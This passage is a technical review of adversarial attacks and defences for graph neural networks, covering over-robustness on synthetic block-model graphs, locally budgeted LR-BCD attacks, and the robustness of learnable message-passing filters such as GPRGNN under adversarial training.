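The synthetic graphs come from a contextual stochastic block model, which assigns each of 1,000 nodes to one of two classes with equal probability. It then draws 21 features for each node from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the node's class, and joins each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.63% if they share a class and 0.15% if they do not. The average node has 3.18 neighbours in its own class and 0.74 in the other, almost the same as in Cora.

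A parameter $K$ sets the distance between the two class means, measured in standard deviations of the features. At $K=0.1$, the features are almost useless for telling the classes apart, and at $K=5$ they are enough on their own. For each of eight values of $K$, Gosch and colleagues generated ten training graphs and sampled a new node 1,000 times for each graph.

Since the probabilities are known, the best possible classifier simply picks the more likely class given the features, the edges and the labels of the existing nodes. An edge is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes, and the natural logarithm of 4.2 is about 1.44. If the classes are about equal in size, the log-odds of class A are therefore roughly

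$$F + 1.44\,(n_A - n_B)$$

where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of neighbours in each class and $F$ is the evidence from the features. The best label is A if the result is positive. Deleting an edge to a class-A node and adding one to a class-B node both lower the log-odds by 1.44. Gosch and colleagues prove that these are the most efficient ways to change the best label.

On average, $F$ adds $K^2/2$ to the log-odds of the true class. This is 0.5 at $K=1$, about a third of the effect of one edge, and 4.5 at $K=3$, about the effect of three edges. With $K=1$, a class-A node with average features and three neighbours, all in class A, has log-odds of $0.5 + 3\times1.44$, or about 4.8, in favour of A. Three harmful changes bring them down to 0.5, and a fourth changes the best label to B.

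The next table gives the percentage of new nodes whose best label changed after an attack that added edges to nodes of the other class.

| Edges added at the node | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=1.5$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2 | 9.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 31.2 | 25.7 | 19.8 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 53.8 | 46.8 | 38.2 | 28.8 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 73.0 | 66.6 | 58.1 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
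| As many as its degree | 60.0 | 55.4 | 49.1 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Its degree plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 92.9 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

When edges carry much of the information, even three or four changes often alter a node's best label. At $K=1.5$, the best classifier reaches 93.1% accuracy with the edges and 76.5% without them. In this setting, a number of changes equal to a node's degree alters the best label for about half the nodes. A global budget can permit far more changes than that at a single node.

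These results depend on what counts as the right label. Adding an edge can change which class the evidence favours, but not the class the node received when the graph was generated. Similarly, a fraudster who adds links to honest accounts is still a fraudster, and a bank would want the model to keep predicting fraud. But an honest customer could have the same features and links without any attack, and the model has to give both accounts the same label. If such customers outnumber disguised fraudsters, keeping the fraud label will cause more errors than it prevents. The synthetic reference assumes that nobody is tampering with the graph, so it is a good guide when attacks are rare but gets less reliable as they become more common.

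#### How much measured robustness is over-robustness

To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count how many changes a prediction withstands, divide by the node's degree and average over the nodes. They then repeat the count but stop at the point where the best label changes. Over-robustness is the share of the first result that is missing from the second:

$$R^{\mathrm{over}} = 1 - \frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}$$

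Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the reference, $R(f)$ is the ordinary measure, and $R(f,g)$ is the measure that stops when the label changes. If a model withstands three changes at every node but the third change also alters the best label, $R^{\mathrm{over}}$ is one third.

The tests used two kinds of attack on ordinary models. The weak attack connects the target node to nodes of the other class whose features are very similar to its own. The stronger one is Nettack, Zügner and colleagues' attack on individual nodes. Each attack could make as many changes as the target node had edges.

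| Model | Weak attack, $K=0.5$ | Nettack, $K=0.5$ | Weak attack, $K=1.5$ | Nettack, $K=1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 35.6% | 26.4% | 25.5% | 25.0% |
| GCN | 30.3% | 11.4% | 19.8% | 2.4% |
| Label propagation | 13.7% | 5.4% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| GCN with label propagation | 20.9% | 3.6% | 15.2% | 1.1% |

The GCN has little over-robustness under Nettack because its predictions usually change before the best label does. The MLP withstands every edge attack, but a quarter or more of its apparent robustness is over-robustness. Adversarial training tries to make a GNN withstand the whole perturbation set, and a model that fully succeeded against Nettack with this budget would have about as much over-robustness as the MLP. Gosch and colleagues did not test adversarially trained models, so their results don't show how much over-robustness such training adds in practice.

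Their results do not invalidate ordinary robustness tests. With strong attacks, models ranked in the same order whether or not the measure accounted for changes in the best label, though the order could change considerably with weak attacks.

Label propagation reduces over-robustness by using the known labels of neighbours when it makes a prediction, as the best classifier does and a GCN does not. It repeats the step

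$$F^{(t)} = \alpha\,D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}F^{(t-1)} + (1-\alpha)\,Y$$

where $F^{(t)}$ holds the class scores of every node after $t$ steps and $D$ is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. $Y$ contains the known labels and, in the combined model, the GCN's predicted probabilities for the other nodes. The number $\alpha$ sets how much weight the neighbours receive. Adding this step raised the GCN's accuracy from 71.5% to 86.1% at $K=0.5$ and from 87.3% to 89.8% at $K=1.5$. At $K=5$, where the features are enough, it lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 94.7%.

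#### Robustness without a loss of accuracy

Gosch and colleagues also prove that a model classifying a new node need not sacrifice accuracy for robustness, provided that the definition of robustness accounts for changes in the best label. A model that agrees with the best classifier on every graph has no adversarial examples, no over-robustness, and the lowest possible error on clean graphs.

The proof assumes that the chosen type of model can represent the best classifier. It doesn't show that a GCN can, or that training would find the right parameters. Minimising only adversarial examples and over-robustness would also not be enough, because a model that always gave the opposite of the best answer would have neither. Both definitions require a correct prediction on the clean graph.

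#### Why preserving degrees does not preserve labels

Swapping the ends of two edges can defeat the degree-distribution safeguard of Zügner and colleagues. If one edge joins two class-A nodes and another joins two class-B nodes, exchanging one end of each produces two edges that connect different classes, while every node keeps its degree. Repeating the swap can turn a graph whose edges mostly join nodes of the same class into one whose edges mostly join nodes of different classes.

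Gosch and colleagues found that requiring Nettack to preserve the degree distribution made almost no difference to the over-robustness they measured on synthetic graphs with a few highly connected hubs.

On real graphs, the best label is unknown, so the evidence is indirect. Gosch and colleagues used Cora-ML, where nodes are papers and edges are citations, and connected nodes to similar nodes of one other class until a GCN changed its prediction. For nodes with one edge, the prediction withstood a median of more than ten added edges. A paper with ten or more citations to another field and one to its own may well belong to the other field. But the added papers were chosen for their similar features, so the GCN may have received little evidence for the other class. Gosch and colleagues suspect over-robustness only among the most robust predictions, since the least robust ones probably account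 for the GCN's vulnerability to attacks.

### Limiting the changes at each node

The obvious remedy is a local budget at each node, but this makes the attack harder to compute. PR-BCD meets its global budget by subtracting the same number from all the flip weights, which cannot satisfy thousands of separate limits. Projecting onto the nearest point that satisfies them all takes a lot of computation. Gosch and colleagues therefore replaced the projection step in their attack, LR-BCD, and treated the choice of flips as a knapsack problem.

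In a knapsack problem, the aim is to pack the most valuable items without exceeding the capacity of a bag. Here the items are edge flips, and the capacities are the global budget $\Delta$ and a local budget $\Delta_u$ for every node $u$. A flip between $u$ and $v$ has the value $S_{uv}$, its score after the latest gradient step. Its weight $w_{uv}$ is the same score clipped to the range from 0 to 1. The attack chooses what fraction $C_{uv}$ of each flip to keep:

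$$\max_{0\le C\le 1}\ \sum_{u<v} S_{uv}C_{uv} \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{u<v} w_{uv}C_{uv}\le\Delta,\qquad \sum_{v} w_{uv}C_{uv}\le\Delta_u \ \text{ for every } u$$

LR-BCD solves this approximately with a greedy rule. It sorts the flips from highest to lowest score and accepts each one that fits within the global budget and the local budgets of both endpoints. Sorting a block of $b$ candidates takes time proportional to $b\log b$.

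When the attack selects whole edges at the end, every flip has a weight of 1. Suppose the global budget is 2 and each of four nodes has a local budget of 1:

| Flip | Score | Greedy decision |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.9 | Accept, which uses up the budgets of a and b |
| ac | 0.8 | Reject, because a has no budget left |
| bd | 0.7 | Reject, because b has no budget left |
| cd | 0.5 | Accept |

The greedy rule gets a total of 1.4, while flipping ac and bd would give 1.5. Taking the best single flip blocks the best pair. With a local budget of 1, however, the greedy total is always at least half the best total, because each accepted flip can block at most two flips from the best solution, and neither can score higher than the accepted flip.

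The same conflict can have a lasting effect during the search, when the weights are fractions. If the scores in the example are also the weights, accepting ab leaves a and b with a budget of 0.1 each, so ac and bd no longer fit. The published pseudo-code sets the weights of ac and bd to zero. The attack then replaces them with new random pairs in the next round, and they can return only if they are drawn again. The description in the text instead gives a blocked flip a fraction of the remaining budget, which could keep it in the search.

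Gosch and colleagues tested the greedy rule by running LR-BCD on Cora-ML without local limits, and found that it did about as much damage as PR-BCD. This suggests that greedy selection works well under a global budget. The experiment doesn't test conflicts like the one in the example, which arise only when nodes have local limits. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report that their evolutionary search outperforms earlier attacks under local limits too, so accuracy after LR-BCD probably overstates how robust a model is.

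### Allowing half of a node's degree

For most graphs, Gosch and colleagues set the local budget to half the node's degree, rounded down:

$$\Delta_u = \left\lfloor d_u/2 \right\rfloor$$

Insertions and deletions both count toward this budget. A node with two or three edges can have one change, and a node with twenty can have ten. A node with one edge has a budget of zero, so the attacker can neither delete its edge nor add another. On OGB arXiv, where the budget is a quarter of the degree, every node with three or fewer edges has a budget of zero.

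The synthetic graphs give some support to this rule. Suppose the features are uninformative and a node has $s$ neighbours in its own class and $t$ in the other. Each harmful change reduces the lead $s-t$ by one, so after changes equal to half the degree it is

$$s-t-\frac{s+t}{2} = \frac{s-3t}{2}$$

The best label stays the same if more than three quarters of the neighbours share the node's class. In the synthetic graphs, the average share is 81%, only just above this threshold. The rule should preserve the label at nodes with uniform neighbourhoods, but not necessarily at nodes with mixed ones.

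However, the rule does not match how vulnerable nodes are. In the earlier averaging examples, a node with twenty neighbours at 0.5 needed six false edges before its prediction changed, and the rule allows ten. A node with two neighbours needed only one, which the rule also allows. A node with one neighbour is at least as easy to mislead, but the rule forbids any direct change to it. The attacker can still affect it indirectly by changing its neighbour's edges, if the neighbour has a budget.

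Exempt nodes raise robust accuracy because they stay in the test set even though the attacker can't change their edges. On Cora-ML with a 25% budget, an undefended GCN scored 48.5% under LR-BCD and 38.0% under PR-BCD. Since the model is the same, the 10.5-point difference comes from LR-BCD's tighter limits and any weakness in the attack. Gosch and colleagues do not report how much of the difference comes from nodes with one edge. Reporting accuracy by degree would show this, as would repeating the test with a minimum budget of one.

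Comparing an attack with a more tightly limited one can also show that it missed the worst case. With the same global budget, PR-BCD can produce every graph that LR-BCD can, so the true worst case under PR-BCD's limits must be at least as bad. Yet on Citeseer with a 25% budget, an undefended graph attention network (a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour) scored 29.4% under LR-BCD and 35.7% under PR-BCD, so PR-BCD evidently missed graphs that would have done more damage.

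### What the two budgets teach a model

The choice of budget also affects how a model uses a node's neighbours. Gosch and colleagues studied this with GPRGNN, which learns a coefficient $\gamma_k$ for information that has travelled $k$ steps through the graph, with $k$ from 0 to 10. They trained one version normally, one against LR-BCD and one against PR-BCD, using a 20% global budget for both attacks.

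After training with PR-BCD, $\gamma_0$ and $\gamma_2$ were large, $\gamma_4$ was smaller, and the coefficients for odd numbers of steps were close to zero. The pattern was the same on Citeseer, Cora, Cora-ML and PubMed. Gosch and colleagues explain that $\gamma_0$ represents the node's own features, and that information travelling an even number of steps can go to a neighbour and return to the same node. They conclude that the model suppresses most information from other nodes. The coefficients resemble those found previously on graphs whose edges carry no useful information. After training with LR-BCD, the model still used the graph's general structure.

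Weight returning to the starting node explains only part of the pattern. GPRGNN, like a GCN, counts each node as its own neighbour. In a graph where every node has three other neighbours and there are no short cycles, two steps leave 25% of the weight on the starting node, 37.5% on its direct neighbours and 37.5% on nodes two steps away. A large $\gamma_2$ therefore still brings in a good deal of information from other nodes.

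The spectral filters describe the same models in terms of frequency. A low-frequency signal is similar at neighbouring nodes, and a high-frequency signal differs between them. If two joined nodes have the values 1.0 and 0.6, the low-frequency part is their average, 0.8, and the high-frequency part is each node's difference from that average, +0.2 and −0.2. A GCN layer replaces both values with the average, so it acts as a low-pass filter, while an MLP leaves both parts intact.

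Ordinary training also produced a low-pass filter in GPRGNN. PR-BCD training turned it into a high-pass filter, while LR-BCD training kept the low-pass shape but let through more of the other frequencies. A negative coefficient for two steps can have a high-pass effect. For example, with $\gamma_0=0.6$ and $\gamma_2=-0.4$, the two joined nodes would keep 20% of their shared average and 60% of their differences. In a citation network, where neighbours usually belong to the same class, a high-pass filter suppresses much of the information that makes a GNN better than an MLP.

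Gosch and colleagues also plotted how strongly the trained model connects each pair of nodes in the Karate Club graph, a small social network. The model made almost no use of the graph when trained with only a global budget, but still used it when trained with local limits.

The accuracies suggest that "almost ignored" is too strong for the citation networks. On Cora-ML, the GPRGNN trained with PR-BCD had a clean accuracy of 82.5%, which fell to 69.0% under a PR-BCD attack with a 25% budget. A model that ignored edges would have lost nothing. Clean accuracy also differed little between the two kinds of training:

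| Graph | Trained with LR-BCD | Trained with PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.4% | 79.9% |
| Cora-ML | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Citeseer | 73.7% | 72.6% |
| PubMed | 80.5% | 80.4% |
| WikiCS | 73.3% | 73.2% |

Local limits clearly changed the learned filters, but Cora was the only dataset where they improved clean accuracy by more than about one point. Self-training may have narrowed the gap, since the pseudo-labels give the model more information about the features. Which training method works better under attack depends partly on the attack used in the test.

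### Limits that come from the application

Setting each node's local budget to half its degree is a convenient rule, but Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general method for choosing the best local budget. They argue that experts in each field should set it, because the process that generates a real graph is usually unknown.

Limiting the number of changed edges also treats all changes as equally easy, but they rarely are. In their studies of money laundering and intrusion detection, Heijmans, Galli and their colleagues instead based the limits on what a launderer or an intruder controls. For money laundering, this keeps the labels correct no matter how many payments the attacker redirects. In a citation network, the limits might similarly allow new citations only from new papers.

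In a few tasks, logic determines how a change affects the right answer. Adding a condition to a logical formula that has no solution cannot give it one, so a model trained to recognise unsolvable formulas can safely train on any number of such additions. Gosch and colleagues point to combinatorial optimisation as a field where adversarial training already uses this kind of knowledge. Such certainty is rare in node classification, where the defender has to judge which changes an attacker could make and which of them would leave the label intact.

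## Architectures that can adjust their message passing

Training against realistic attacks helps only if the model can change how much it relies on a node's edges. A GCN has little ability to do this because its formula fixes the proportions in which each node mixes its own numbers with its neighbours'. Its weight matrices only transform those numbers. For example, the earlier node with evidence 0.2, two neighbours at 0.5 and a false one at −2.0 needs more than 0.625 of the weight on its own evidence, but the averaging layer gives it a quarter, and training cannot change that share.

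A GCN can still learn to shrink extreme evidence before averaging. If it reduced −2.0 to −0.6 and left the other values alone, the average would be 0.15 and the prediction would not change. But the same transformation would also weaken strong evidence from genuine neighbours. Gosch and colleagues therefore used models that learn the mixing proportions along with their other parameters. They call the result of training such a model on attacked graphs "robust diffusion".

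### Message passing as a polynomial

These models first apply an MLP to each node's features. This gives a matrix $H$ of class scores that don't depend on the edges. The models then spread the scores through the graph:

$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\,P^k H, \qquad P = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}$$

Multiplying by $P$ combines each node's scores with those of its neighbours, exactly as in a GCN layer. $P^k$ repeats the step $k$ times, so $P^kH$ brings in scores from up to $k$ edges away. The coefficient $\gamma_k$ sets how much that term counts. Several familiar models differ only in their coefficients:

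| Model | Coefficients |
|---|---|
| MLP, which ignores edges | $\gamma_0 = 1$, all others zero |
| One GCN layer | Only $\gamma_1$ differs from zero |
| APPNP | $\gamma_k = \alpha(1-\alpha)^k$ for $k<K$, and $\gamma_K = (1-\alpha)^K$ |
| GPRGNN | Training sets every $\gamma_k$ |

Changing $\gamma_1$ in a GCN multiplies all the scores by the same number, which the weight matrix can already do, so the GCN's filter is fixed up to scale. Stacking layers with nonlinear functions between them adds some flexibility, but the model still has no separate weight for each distance.

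APPNP takes its coefficients from personalised PageRank, which describes a random walk that returns to its starting node with probability $\alpha$ at each step. Gosch and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 10$, which gives a node's own scores a coefficient of 0.1, the next term 0.09, and the tenth and last term about 0.35. These coefficients stay the same whatever attacks are used in training.

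The averaging layer shows what learned coefficients can achieve for two nodes, the attacked node and the earlier one with evidence −0.2 and a single genuine neighbour at 1.0. Both nodes belong to class A, which the layer predicts when the score is positive.

| Coefficients | Attacked node | Node that needs its neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: $\gamma_0=1$, $\gamma_1=0$ | 0.20 | −0.20, wrong |
| GCN: $\gamma_0=0$, $\gamma_1=1$ | −0.20, wrong | 0.40 |
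| Learned: $\gamma_0=0.6$, $\gamma_1=0.4$ | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Training finds such a compromise the same way it finds the other parameters. On an attacked graph, a larger $\gamma_1$ raises the loss at nodes with false neighbours and lowers it at nodes that depend on genuine ones, and the gradient sums both effects. However, GPRGNN with $K=10$ has only 11 coefficients, and they apply to the whole graph. It can give two-step neighbours less weight than direct ones, but it can't give one direct neighbour less weight than another.

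ChebNetII, the other learnable model that Gosch and colleagues tested, works with frequencies. In the polynomial above, a signal that belongs to the eigenvalue $\mu$ of $P$ comes out multiplied by $\sum_k \gamma_k\mu^k$. With enough terms, such a polynomial can approximate any continuous filter, so adversarial training can in principle choose the most robust filter that still fits the labels. ChebNetII learns the filter's values $h_j$ at $K+1$ chosen points $x_j$ and runs a polynomial through them:

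$$Z = \sum_{k=0}^{K} c_k\,T_k(L)\,H, \qquad c_k = \frac{2}{K+1}\sum_{j=0}^{K} h_j\,T_k(x_j), \qquad x_j = \cos\left(\frac{j+1/2}{K+1}\,\pi\right)$$

Here $L$ is a normalised adjacency matrix without self-connections, and $c_0$ is half the value given by the formula. The Chebyshev polynomials are defined by $T_0(x)=1$, $T_1(x)=x$ and $T_k(x)=2x\,T_{k-1}(x)-T_{k-2}(x)$. The points $x_j$ lie closer together near the ends of the range, which prevents large oscillations of the polynomial there. Gosch and colleagues print the formula with the learned numbers outside the sum over $j$. This must be a mistake, because the values $T_k(x_j)$ sum to zero over $j$ for every $k$ from 1 to $K$, so the model's output would not depend on the edges.

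### Accuracy on new nodes

Gosch and colleagues tested the models inductively on the citation networks Cora, Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed, the much larger OGB arXiv, WikiCS, and two graphs in which neighbouring nodes tend to have different labels. GPRGNN and APPNP both used an MLP with 64 hidden units and ten propagation steps. Adversarial training used a budget of 20%, and each test attack targeted the trained model. The results are averages over three random splits. Their version of Citeseer has 2,110 papers, so a 10% test set contains about 211, and one paper changes the accuracy on a split by almost half a percentage point.

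On Citeseer, an LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget cut the accuracy of a standard GCN from 72.0% to 45.3%. The accuracy of the adversarially trained GPRGNN fell only from 73.7% to 70.1%.

The robust model in this comparison has a different architecture and also uses self-training and adversarial training. Self-training is legitimate in an inductive test, but it involves no attacks. The ablation experiments allow the three changes to be added one at a time. The table shows accuracy under LR-BCD with a 25% budget, and the middle columns give the gain from each step in percentage points.

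| Graph | Standard GCN | Switch to GPRGNN | Add self-training | Add adversarial training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 45.3% | 5.5 | 12.9 | 6.4 | 70.1% |
| Cora | 47.9% | 13.8 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 70.0% |
| Cora-ML | 48.5% | 8.6 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 74.4% |
| PubMed | 52.8% | 1.2 | 7.8 | 12.9 | 74.7% |

On Citeseer, GPRGNN beat the standard GCN by 18.4 points with self-training alone and by 24.8 points once adversarial training was added. Adversarial training accounts for about a quarter of the total gain on Citeseer, a ninth on Cora, a third on Cora-ML and more than half on PubMed.

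Adversarial training nevertheless helps GPRGNN more than it helps models with fixed coefficients. The next table shows how many points it added to self-training, again with a 25% budget. Training and testing used the same attack.

| Graph | GCN, LR-BCD | APPNP, LR-BCD | GPRGNN, LR-BCD | GCN, PR-BCD | APPNP, PR-BCD | GPRGNN, PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6.4 | −1.7 | 0.6 | 6.7 |
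| Cora | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 5.5 |
| Cora-ML | 3.6 | 2.8 | 8.9 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 14.1 |
| PubMed | 2.8 | 3.9 | 12.9 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 18.0 |

The comparison between APPNP and GPRGNN is the most informative, because the two models differ almost only in whether they learn their coefficients. GPRGNN gained more in all eight cases. With three splits per result, many of the standard errors are between one and four points, so the 2.4 points on Cora could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the pattern across all eight cases.

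The order of the steps also matters, because Gosch and colleagues did not train GPRGNN adversarially without self-training on these graphs. Liu and colleagues, who proposed training with graph subspace energy, did train it this way on Citeseer. Direct training against LR-BCD raised accuracy under a 25% LR-BCD attack from 45.1% to 53.8% for GPRGNN, but only from 56.0% to 57.8% for APPNP. GPRGNN's larger gain is only weak support for the pattern, because their undefended GPRGNN was an unreliable baseline and APPNP was more accurate under attack with and without adversarial training.

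### A second test on Cora

In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park (2025) repeated the comparison on Cora with the same kind of split and the same training budget. The figures are accuracies under attacks with a 25% budget, and the adversarially trained models were trained on the same attack used in the test.

| Model and training | LR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---|---|
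| GCN, standard | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| GCN, self-trained | 60.7% | 52.7% |
| GCN, self-trained and adversarial | 62.8% | 51.7% |
| APPNP, self-trained | 62.1% | 54.7% |
| APPNP, self-trained and adversarial | 63.4% | 55.3% |
| GPRGNN, self-trained | 60.2% | 51.8% |
| GPRGNN, self-trained and adversarial | 64.8% | 61.1% |

Adversarial training again helped GPRGNN most and did little for the fixed models, but the learnable architecture's advantage was much smaller than in the first tests. Without adversarial training, GPRGNN was no more robust than a self-trained GCN. After training against LR-BCD, it led APPNP by 1.4 points, compared with the 7.4 points Gosch and colleagues found on the same graph. Its robust accuracy was also about five points lower than in their tests under both attacks. GPRGNN kept a clear lead over the other models in the table only under PR-BCD.

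### Other architectures

Soft Median GDC, the main rival defence in the first tests, replaces the weighted mean of a node's neighbours with a smooth version of the median, so a neighbour far from the others gets little weight. Under the LR-BCD attack with a 25% budget, it scored 61.5% on Citeseer, 62.7% on Cora and 65.5% on Cora-ML, 7 to 9 points below the adversarially trained GPRGNN.

This comparison favours GPRGNN, because Soft Median had neither self-training nor adversarial training. A GPRGNN without either scored 50.8%, 61.7% and 57.1% on the same graphs, so Soft Median was the more robust architecture when both had ordinary training. In Lee and Park's tests, an ordinarily trained Soft Median reached 64.1% under LR-BCD and 60.0% under PR-BCD, almost level with the adversarially trained GPRGNN, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 77.4%. Soft Median never received the same training as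 GPRGNN in these comparisons, though this should be possible because its gradient passes through the smooth median.

GRAND instead drops the features of randomly chosen nodes during training and teaches the model to make the same prediction for several such versions of the graph. In a separate set of runs on Citeseer by Gosch and colleagues, GRAND's accuracy stayed below 60% under LR-BCD with a 25% budget, while the adversarially trained GPRGNN reached 64.6%. GPRGNN had reached 70.1% with the same training and attack in their main experiment, so differences of a few points between sets of runs deserve little weight.

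Flexible message passing alone doesn't make a network robust. A graph attention network (GAT) computes a weight for each neighbour from the features of both nodes, so unlike GPRGNN it can treat a suspicious neighbour differently from the rest, but an attacker can exploit this. The weights at a node always add up to 1, and each is proportional to the exponential of a score. If a node and its two neighbours each score 0 and a false neighbour scores 3, the false neighbour receives 87% of the weight.

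An ordinarily trained GAT did worst under LR-BCD, with accuracy falling to 27.1% on Cora-ML at a 25% budget. Adding adversarial training to self-training raised GAT's accuracy by 12 to 28 points on the four citation networks, a larger gain than any other model's except on PubMed, where GPRGNN gained almost the same amount. The adversarially trained GAT still ended up roughly level with the adversarially trained GCN or a few points below it.

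Gosch and colleagues conclude that an adversarially trained GAT is no more robust than a GCN, although GAT scored higher under PR-BCD. After training against that attack, it scored 59.8% on Citeseer with a 25% budget, compared with 43.8% for the GCN. But the 59.8% overstates GAT's robustness, because the same model scored only 55.6% under LR-BCD, an attack with tighter limits.

ChebNetII also performed worse than its theory would suggest. With adversarial training, its accuracy on Citeseer under LR-BCD reached 61.7%, about the same as Soft Median's. It remained less robust than Soft Median on Cora and Cora-ML, and on Cora, training against LR-BCD made it 1.7 points less robust than self-training alone. Its clean accuracy on Cora was 6.7 points below the GCN's, with a standard error of 9.6, which suggests that training failed on at least one of the three splits. ChebNetII and GPRGNN can represent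 similar filters, so their results probably differ because training finds a good filter more easily in one than in the other.

Copying the general shape of a robust filter recovers little of its robustness. EvenNet's polynomial contains only even powers, much like the filter that GPRGNN learned from training against PR-BCD. Lee and Park tested EvenNet on Cora without adversarial training. With a 25% attack budget, it scored 54.9% under LR-BCD and 51.7% under PR-BCD, about the same as an ordinary GPRGNN. The exact coefficients matter, and so does the MLP, which adversarial training adjusts at the same time.

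### Graphs whose neighbours differ

In a heterophilic graph, edges mostly join nodes with different labels. A model can use such edges by subtracting the neighbours' evidence. If a node in class A has evidence 0.2 and two neighbours at −0.5, the average of all three is about −0.27. With $\gamma_0=1$ and $\gamma_1=-0.5$, the score becomes 0.33 and the prediction is correct. A GCN layer could reverse the sign of all its scores, but the node's own evidence would then count against its own class.

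Gosch and colleagues generated heterophilic graphs by swapping the two edge probabilities in the synthetic model fitted to Cora, so that edges between classes became about four times as likely as edges within them. On the clean graphs, a GCN reached 62.0% accuracy and GPRGNN 86.5%. Under LR-BCD with a 25% budget, the GCN scored 45.1%, an ordinary GPRGNN 59.6% and an adversarially trained one 67.0%. Every node in the training graph had a known label, so self-training could not have contributed to the 7.4-point difference between the two versions of GPRGNN. The gain therefore comes from adversarial training itself, which lowered clean accuracy by one point.

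Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, is a less convincing case. Under the same attack, the adversarially trained GPRGNN's accuracy fell from 37.8% to 33.8%, while a normally trained one fell from 40.0% to 28.4% and a GCN from 42.0% to 15.8%. But none of these models predicts the labels well even without an attack. Part of the robustness could come from ignoring the edges, and Gosch and colleagues report no MLP results on Squirrel to check this.

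### The conflict with stability theory

A branch of graph signal processing derives conditions under which a filter's output changes little when the graph does. Let $\lambda = 1-\mu$ be the frequency, which runs from 0 for signals that are smooth across edges to at most 2. One such condition, known as integral Lipschitz continuity, requires the filter's response $g$ to satisfy

$$|\lambda\, g'(\lambda)| \le C$$

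for some small constant $C$. The response may change quickly at low frequencies but has to level off at high ones. This favours smooth filters, and it excludes those that separate high frequencies from one another sharply.

Gosch and colleagues point out, however, that the broader filter GPRGNN learned from training on LR-BCD attacks satisfies the condition less well than the ordinary filter. The model with the broader filter was nevertheless far more robust.

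The two findings are compatible because the theory gives only an upper limit on how far the output can move, so a filter that breaks the condition may still be stable under the attacks that matter. The limit also depends on the scale of the scores, because multiplying them all by ten makes $C$ ten times larger without changing any prediction. The condition doesn't always favour ordinary message passing. A GCN layer has the response $1-\lambda$, so $|\lambda g'(\lambda)|$ can reach 2. The compromise with $\gamma_0=0.6$ and $\gamma_1=0.4$ has the response $1-0.4\lambda$, so the same quantity never exceeds 0.8. For an MLP, whose response is constant, it is zero.

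Later theory also focuses on the output. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) holds the filter $g$ fixed and studies $\|(g(S)-g(S_p))X\|_F^2$, where $S$ and $S_p$ are matrices for the original and perturbed graphs. This measures the total movement of the representations, whereas robust accuracy depends on how many nodes cross a class boundary. Adversarial training can change both the filter and that boundary.

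Some recent designs still build in smoothness. *Adaptive Branch Specialization in Spectral-Spatial Graph Neural Networks for Certified Robustness* (2025) proposes SpecSphere, a model with one branch for attacks on edges and another for attacks on features. The edge branch is a learnable Chebyshev filter with a penalty that pushes it towards low frequencies. A gate weights the two branches separately at each node, partly according to how often the node's neighbours share its label. Unlike GPRGNN, SpecSphere can therefore use a different branch for a node in an unreliable neighbourhood. However, the low-pass penalty rules out the high-pass filters that GPRGNN learned under PR-BCD.

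*Convex--Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that high-order polynomial filters are harder to train and more sensitive to changes in the graph. It proposes second-order filters instead, with an explicit constraint on whether the response curves upwards or downwards. ChebNetII's trouble on Cora is consistent with high-order filters being harder to train. However, high-order filters are not always fragile, since GPRGNN's tenth-order filter was the most robust one in the tests on citation networks. A second-order filter may still be enough, because the coefficients that GPRGNN learned from PR-BCD were large mainly for zero and two steps.

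### A min-max problem inside the layer

Adversarial training needs a new attack in every epoch. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Adversarial Diffusion Convolution*, tried to avoid this by solving a small min-max problem once and building the solution into the layer. (This is a different group from the one that proposed graph subspace energy.) Their starting point is the view of message passing as denoising. Given the features $X$, find smoother features $F$ that minimise

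$$\|F-X\|_F^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{tr}\left(F^{\top}LF\right)$$

where $L = I-P$ is now the graph Laplacian and $\lambda$ is a chosen constant. The first term keeps $F$ close to $X$, and the second adds up squared differences across edges. The solution is approximately a polynomial in $P$ with APPNP's coefficients, where $\alpha = 1/(\lambda+1)$.

The adversarial version lets an attacker replace $L$ with any matrix $L'$ within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, so as to make the second term as large as possible. The worst change has the same direction as $FF^{\top}$, which gives a closed formula:

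$$\max_{\|L'-L\|_F\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{tr}\left(F^{\top}L'F\right) = \mathrm{tr}\left(F^{\top}LF\right) + \varepsilon\,\|FF^{\top}\|_F$$

The attacker thus adds a penalty on the size of the representations. Solving for $F$ and replacing the unknown $F$ with $X$ on the right-hand side leads to the same polynomial as before, but with a different matrix in place of $P$:

$$T = P - \varepsilon\,\frac{XX^{\top}}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F}$$

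This attacker is much simpler than PR-BCD. It doesn't use the labels or the classifier, and it spreads small fractional changes over the whole matrix instead of adding or deleting edges. The entries of $XX^{\top}$ are large for nodes with similar features, so the sign in the formula makes the solution weaken the links between similar nodes, whereas a defence against false edges should do the opposite.

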